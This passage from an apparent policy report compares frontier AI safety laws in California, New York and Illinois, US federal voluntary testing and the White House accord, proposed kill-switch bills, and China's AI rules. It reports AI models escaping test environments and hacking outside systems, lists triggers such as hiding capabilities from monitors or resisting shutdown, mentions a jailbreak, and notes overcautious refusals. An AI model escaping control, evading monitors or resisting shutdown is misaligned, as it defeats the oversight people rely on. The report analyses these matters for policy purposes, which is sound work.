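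SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, the written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but dropped the shutdown capability, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists other provisions Wiener gave up during the session to meet his opponents' concerns. Earlier drafts had required independent audits from 2030, let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, protected contractors who reported dangers, and set a maximum fine of $10 million, compared with $1 million in the final law.

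SB 53 also has a revenue test, which SB 1047 lacked. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" with a few basic duties. To spare smaller companies, legislators applied most duties only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Newsom's experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. Business groups quoted that warning in opposing the bill. They had a point, and SB 53 is if anything more open than SB 1047 to the objection Newsom raised in his veto message. Californian officials, unlike the European Commission, also cannot designate a capable model that falls below the compute threshold.

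### The three laws compared

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that follows California's SB 53, often word for word. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also largely follows SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

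| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Full duties apply to | models over 10^26 FLOP costing over $100 million | developers over 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | same as California | same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
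| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | no | yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | employees and contractors | employees who manage serious risks | none in the Act | yes |
| Review of thresholds | yearly regulation | yearly advice to legislators | yearly report to legislators | yearly report to legislators |

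In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BillTrack50 lists New York's fines, which are far below the $10 million and $30 million that IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports for the version the legislature first passed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text also omits whistleblower protection. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the Illinois fines.

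All three laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The three laws leave fraud, bias and job losses to other laws.

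Under California's SB 53 (text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page), a large developer must publish its safety plan, formally a "frontier AI framework". With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential assessments of the risk from using a model inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the schedule.

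Whistleblowers matter more under a law without inspectors, since officials mostly see what the company sends them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If a court finds that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Outside testers and auditors do not have this protection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois also has protections and a confidential reporting channel for employees.

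The definition of a "critical safety incident" may be the weakest part of the shared template. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

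In the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Nobody is known to have been injured. Under this wording, the companies would have had to report the break-ins only if the models had also deceived their developers, and lawyers could argue about whether the tests were exempt. SB 1047 would have required developers to report autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That requirement would probably have covered both cases.

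### Binding developers to their own plans

The California, New York and Illinois laws each require developers to write a plan covering ten topics, such as how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to release a model. The laws don't specify which tests a model must pass or how much risk is acceptable. Developers decide what to write on each topic, but they must then follow their plans and can be fined if they don't, even if a plan is stricter than anything the legislature would have required.

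Binding developers to safety plans they write themselves is a sensible answer to the pacing problem. If engineers discover a new danger in March, their company can add a test for it in April, and the test is binding without a vote by the California or New York legislature. Each developer must review its plan at least once a year. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill legally required practices that the company and several rivals already followed, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047.

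Nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from rewriting its plan to require less of itself. The company needs no approval, gives no advance notice and has 30 days to publish the change, so it could weaken the plan, release a model and explain the change afterwards. The text does not settle whether the old plan still binds the company until it publishes the change. Companies also have an incentive to promise little, because that leaves them with fewer commitments they could break. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

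However, a developer cannot easily weaken its plan in secret. It has to give reasons for the change, it must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and employees who know such statements are false can report them to the attorney general. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition would give companies growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 removes the advantage of disclosing less, but it does much less about the advantage of testing less, since a company can cut testing openly and accept the criticism. Bad publicity will probably restrain a company while its rivals keep stricter plans, but it will probably have little effect if they all relax their plans together.

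SB 1047 had a partial remedy. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether the developer's protocol was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models. A company that fell behind its peers would therefore have been taking a legal risk. However, nobody could have known what "reasonable" meant until a judge decided.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for audits of AI developers. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can forbid copying and require the work to be done on its premises. The company then publishes the report with redactions. Auditors should catch a developer that ignores its plan, but they have no mandate to fail one whose plan is weak, because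 they audit compliance with the Act, which sets no minimum level of safety.

New York may end up with more control over what the plans contain. Its law requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad power to make rules and may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require the office to review its regulations every year in light of new science and recent incidents.

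### Review, enforcement and the power to stop a model

Each law provides for some planned adaptation, but only through advice that legislators can ignore. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. New York's office must start reporting in 2028 and the Illinois emergency agency in 2029, and their reports must include any amendments they recommend. California's threshold will stay at 10^26 FLOP until the legislature passes a new bill, however much more efficient training becomes.

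In early December 2026, only California's law was in force and could be enforced. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, though employees can bring their own cases over retaliation. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how the law is working. The fines are unlikely to deter companies. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, whereas the EU's maximum is 3%. Business groups called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Their complaint is stronger for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold.

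SB 53 gives no official the power to halt training, block a release or order a withdrawal. New York and Illinois require large developers to file disclosure statements and pay charges. In Illinois, from January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than a safety licence. The laws' sponsors seem aware of these limits. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing development, since the technology was likely to move faster than government action.

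### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can pre-empt state AI laws by statute, and SB 53 provides that it gives way where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump has tried to restrain the states without a statute, through an executive order signed in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to IAPP, it relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. Such an order can put pressure on states, but it does not repeal their laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

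The argument for a single national rule is partly about cost. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. A model is the same product in every state, and a developer that must satisfy fifty regulators will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. State laws are also open to a democratic objection, since Californian legislators end up setting policy for people in Ohio who cannot vote them out. Weapons and foreign adversaries, moreover, are federal matters, and the federal government has the classified information about them. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said that frontier safety was ideally a federal job.

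So far, the three states' laws differ little. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that they have created "essentially a national framework". A developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit will meet most of what the other two states require. Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so most large developers could not afford to leave. But this consistency depends on later states copying the template, and Illinois has already added to it.

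Defenders of the state laws mainly point to the lack of a federal one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework. Pritzker was blunter when he signed the Illinois law, saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them are "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. States have also acted faster than the federal government, and each could borrow from the state laws before its own.

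Much therefore depends on what Congress would replace the state laws with. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 paired a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly federal audits, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). At the 131-day doubling rate, METR's time horizon would grow more than 300-fold during such a freeze, so three years would be a long time to rely on the federal audits if they turned out to be weak. The state laws offer a less sweeping way to defer to federal rules. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, and Illinois extends this to its whole Act if the federal rule also requires audits.

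In early December 2026 the state laws still stood, and no federal standard had replaced them. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the change in control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill setting a federal standard would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

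## Voluntary government testing and the White House accord

American federal officials have tested frontier models by agreement with the companies since 2024. British officials also test models this way. Such agreements can start within months because no legislature has to vote on them.

### Two institutes without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government's technology department. It began as a taskforce on frontier models, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of funding. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which took its current name in February 2025. Just over six months is a very short time to set up a public body, but the institute had no enforceable duties to impose, and the government said at the launch that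 it was not a regulator.

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week in November 2023. By August 2024 it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI later made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to California Insider. The consultancy EY dates CAISI's announcement to 5 May 2026.

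Testers at both institutes usually work with a model through the developer's own servers, sometimes with some of its safeguards switched off. They look for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and they can draw on classified knowledge that a company's own testers don't have. The company decides which version they see, how early and for how long. If it refuses access, neither institute can demand the model, fine the company or delay the release. They also can't order a company to fix a problem the tests reveal.

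In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' commitments binding, but 2025 passed without a bill. CAISI is even less secure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that Lutnick created the centre himself, so a later secretary could close it just as easily. The House bill it discusses would write CAISI into law and have it license private auditors to inspect developers, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. Parts of the industry have objected to how much data they would have to share.

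### The executive order of 2 June

Federal policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the chief executives of Wall Street banks. President Trump had repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules within hours of returning to office in 2025, but his officials now began drafting an order on government review of models before release.

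Under the draft order in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, companies would voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 90 days before a wider release. Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives on 21 May but called off the event. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30, without holding a ceremony.

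The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The process would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

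The order's 30-day period ends on the date when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which will usually come before the public release. News reports described the period as a review before public release. Under the order's wording, the government could finish its own tests before banks or power companies received the model. The scope is also narrower than the reports suggest, because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the process. CAISI has no named role, and the Commerce Department's only role is as one of several bodies to be consulted.

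The order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House added that it was not overseeing all new models because doing so would harm free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. According to O'Brien, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but worried that its vague criteria gave the NSA's director enough discretion to punish companies in dispute with the government. His example was Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. Critics mentioned by EY worried that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

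Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. Keeping the tests classified makes sense, because a published hacking benchmark would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Officials could say, without revealing any test questions, which models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and whether they asked for changes.

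### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. The department let some trusted partners have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. These dates come from a letter by five Democratic senators, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

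In the second case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It released the model publicly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

The federal government can therefore stop a model very quickly, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Neither Europe nor any American state has yet done anything comparable. But the Commerce Department used an export control, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and the shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. A company with that ability could have kept serving Americans.

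The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The OpenAI case is better evidence for this view. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI changed its launch on request and then waited for approval. But OpenAI could lawfully have refused, and two cases in one month do not establish that every later model needed permission. An ordinary licensing system would also include published criteria and a right of appeal, and neither company had these. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

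The senators also argued that if customers cannot predict whether an American model will be available next week, some will choose Chinese ones. After the June suspension, the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because American models kept refusing to help. The share price is weak evidence of long-term demand, and the refusals came from the companies' own safeguards, although the senators suggest that an opaque government process encourages companies to be overcautious. They asked for public standards, notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal.

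### The accord and its four layers

By September, Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that its models had got out of a test environment. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

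The accord is a single page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
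2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and listed companies use a similar arrangement for financial risk. Its main advantage, which matters for frontier AI, is that bad news can reach the board without passing through the managers responsible for the product. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

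None of the four layers gives the government access to a model or requires companies to report incidents to the government. The companies choose their own controls, and the auditor assesses whether those controls work, not whether the model is safe to release. The Illinois law on frontier AI has the same weakness, but it at least provides for fines against a company that skips its audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

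The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text is compatible with both views, since it states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which is the closest the accord comes to a revision procedure.

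The accord set no dates. In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. In December the force agreed on deadlines with the six companies, according to a White House statement cited in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

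| Layer of the accord | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

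The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, whereas Illinois gives developers about a year and a half between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. But a company can meet every December deadline by appointing people and publishing a plan. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for a board meeting. The companies also did not promise to publish the auditors' findings.

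The accord's commitments could become enforceable indirectly through California law, which already requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans. A company that wrote its commitments into its plan would risk a fine for breaking them, but nothing requires it to include them.

### The mandatory bills in Congress

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed compulsory access twice. His first bill, the Secure AI Act of July 2026, would give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its commercial release. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. This is much deeper access than querying the model through a company's servers, because testers could retrain it or remove its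 safeguards without asking the company. The bill covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public health, with no compute threshold. A board at the government's standards institute would regularly reassess the tests used to identify such models.

Under the Secure AI Act, the government still could not block a release. The NSA would share its findings as guidance that the developer could ignore. The bill does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished testing after 21 days. After a seven-day warning, a developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale. At that minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, or about 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

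Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would set up an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. On 29 September, the day of the accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz has generally wanted lighter federal rules for AI. His SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for waivers from regulations, on the argument that heavy rules would slow American firms and help China.

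Warner and his colleagues argue that a statute would also help the companies. The government has already shown that it will step in without one, and a law would at least tell developers the procedure in advance. This argument is strong against objections that are mainly about uncertainty, but weaker against Londoño's worry, because a statute would make the NSA's role permanent and a later administration could still abuse it.

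Two weeks earlier another bill had failed in the same way. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wanted the AI Emergency Button Act to require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" to shut it down in an emergency. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Kennedy argued that AI systems able to improve themselves might escape human control. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that Congress did not yet understand the technology and that a broad mandate could apply to search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

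Narrower drafting could address Paul's complaint about breadth. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, according to The Next Web. A doctor's prescription software would fall well outside its scope. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Some reporting linked it to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had escaped a test. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, so the sponsors had written it before the public knew of the escape.

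The Kennedy and Lieu bills differ over who decides when to use the kill switch. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the company, which would lose money every hour its model was off. Under Lieu's House bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The triggers include a model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, hiding a capability from its monitors, resisting shutdown, killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage.

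Fines would reach $2 million a day for having no switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the larger fine is more than a third of daily revenue, so it would be a real deterrent. The bill exempts adversarial tests in controlled conditions. OpenAI could claim this exemption because its models escaped during such a test, but the government would have the better argument, since the conditions were no longer controlled once the models reached another company's network.

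Neither Senate bill lost a vote, and the two objections are little evidence of how many senators would have supported the bills. Other evidence suggests that senators were not close to agreement. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and pre-empt state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bill before the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

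### How many models a government can review

A review period also has to suit the rate at which companies release models. The average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each spends in review (Little's law). Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, or about 0.082 a day. With a 30-day review, Google alone would have an average of 0.082 × 30, or about 2.4, models under review.

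The table adds the other periods that American officials and legislators have proposed. The third column shows, for illustration, the result if three laboratories released models at Google's pace. The last column gives two figures for how much METR's time horizon would grow during the review, the first if it doubles every 131 days and the second if it doubles every 89 days.

| Review period | Models under review, one laboratory | Three laboratories | Growth during the review |
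|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (Secure AI Act) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.12 to 1.18 times |
| 30 days (June order) | 2.4 | 7.3 | 1.17 to 1.26 times |
| 45 days (AI Safety Board bill) | 3.7 | 11.0 | 1.27 to 1.42 times |
| 90 days (draft order) | 7.3 | 22.0 | 1.61 to 2.02 times |

A 90-day review needs three times the staff of a 30-day one only if reviewers use the extra time to do more work. If a thorough evaluation takes 300 days of staff time, such as ten people working for 30 days, four evaluations in 49 days would occupy about 24 people continuously, whether each model waits for 30 days or 90. Three laboratories releasing models at that rate would occupy more than 70 people, about twice the number in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit when its powers took effect. A longer review period mainly helps reviewers cope when several models arrive together.

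A longer review period would burden developers and their customers. At the faster doubling rate, the frontier would advance by a factor of two during a 90-day review, and Google would have seven more models waiting by the end of it. Trump's worry about losing ground to China is somewhat persuasive at 90 days and much less so at 30. The two cases of June 2026 also suggest that officials can often finish sooner, since OpenAI waited 13 days for its public launch and Anthropic was under controls for 18. But those were negotiations about particular concerns, and a full evaluation might well take longer.

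Many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones and need less scrutiny, so reviewers could give most of their time to models that advance the frontier. The June order's threshold allows for this, but it is classified, so nobody outside the process can tell whether it selects the right models.

### Speed without compulsion

Voluntary schemes were faster to set up. The June order went from signature to a reported framework in about two months, and the accord should produce its first auditors in about three, while most of the laws in Europe and the American states took years. Officials can also revise such schemes without a vote, for example by telling a tester this week to look for a new danger. Warner would need both chambers of Congress to change a 45-day period to 60.

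The loss of access has been smaller than critics might have expected, at least among the largest American developers. They have let governments test important models before release, and Google gave officials early access to a specialised cybersecurity model in July. These developers have commercial reasons to cooperate, since the government is both a customer and a potential opponent. The arrangement is weaker for other developers. One that expects a bad result can decline, and so can a new company with no government contracts to lose. The Commerce Department's action in June may have made refusal less attractive, but cooperation that depends on fear of an export control is not really voluntary, and companies have no assurance that cooperating will protect them.

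Disclosure has suffered more. California's law requires developers to publish safety plans and reports, but the public has not seen the federal framework or its results, and may never see the audits under the accord. This makes it hard to tell whether the voluntary system works, because if no serious incident follows a secret review, the reviewers may have prevented one or the model may have been harmless anyway.

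The lack of penalties will matter most when a safety measure becomes expensive. Forming a team and hiring an auditor cost little, so the companies will probably meet the December and January deadlines. Compliance would be harder if an auditor found, a week before a major launch, that a company's controls did not work. Under the accord, the board should then make sure the problem is fixed, but the company has not promised to postpone the launch, and no official could fine it for going ahead.

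Some companies now want testing to be mandatory. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December by Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also proposed firmer arrangements than the accord their companies signed. Microsoft suggests that governments build on the tests and standards that industry already uses, which would let a mandatory system start with the methods and staff of the voluntary one. CAISI could do much of the testing, but Congress would first have to give it the power to require companies to submit their models.

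## China's administrative rules for AI

China has repeatedly brought binding AI rules into force less than a year after publishing the first draft. Government agencies write these rules without a vote by the national legislature. The leading agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and oversees online censorship. It publishes a draft, takes comments for about a month, revises the text with other ministries and issues it.

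### Five rules and their lead times

Each rule covers one kind of product. The first governs recommendation algorithms, which select what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. The second covers synthetic media, meaning images, sound, video and text that AI has made or altered. The third covers generative AI services such as chatbots, and the fourth requires companies to mark AI-made content with visible labels and hidden data in the file. The newest covers AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional contact.

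| Rule | Draft published | In force | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 6 months |
| Synthetic media | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11 months |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| Content labelling | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | nearly 12 months |
| AI companions | December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | about 7 months |

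The dates for the algorithm rule come from the policy database Digital Policy Alert, and those for the final generative AI rule come from Conventus Law. The generative AI rule took four months, in which METR's time horizon would not quite double if it doubled every 131 days. The EU's model rules took 38 months.

This comparison somewhat overstates China's speed advantage. Chinese agencies draft rules in private, and the count starts only when they publish a draft. The Chinese rules are also narrow, and the EU can move quickly on narrow rules too. Its ban on AI-made sexual images will have taken less than 13 months, about a month longer than China's labelling rule.

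Chinese agencies also start enforcing rules before the technical details exist. The generative AI rule took effect in August 2023, but the standards committee TC260 published detailed security requirements only in February 2024. In the meantime, companies had to comply with a general text and ask officials what it meant. The EU, by contrast, postponed its high-risk rules when the standards were late.

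### What a company files

The algorithm rule created a register, and the later rules on synthetic media, generative AI and labelling all refer back to it, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. A company must register if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means it could influence what many people think or do. Within ten working days of launch, the company submits its name, the type and purpose of the algorithm, and its own risk assessment. The CAC then has 30 working days to register the algorithm or explain why it won't.

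Chatbots face a stricter procedure. The generative AI rule requires a security assessment, which the CAC has turned into a separate registration that a company needs before it opens a model to the public. The company submits a file to the CAC's provincial office describing the training data, the instructions for the people who labelled it, the blocked keywords and the results of the company's tests. The provincial office checks the file and can test the model before passing the case to the central office.

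Under TC260's 2024 requirements, a company needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of those questions at random, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from trying to pass with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

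Under Chinese law this is a filing, but it works much like a licence. Officials can return an incomplete file, and a company whose model fails has to fix the model and apply again. The search company Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the authorities cleared it. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered. Officials can also suspend a service after launch or have a foreign one blocked.

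The registration procedure covers services for the public in mainland China. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated in AGORA, exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it under these measures.

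### Why there is no general AI law

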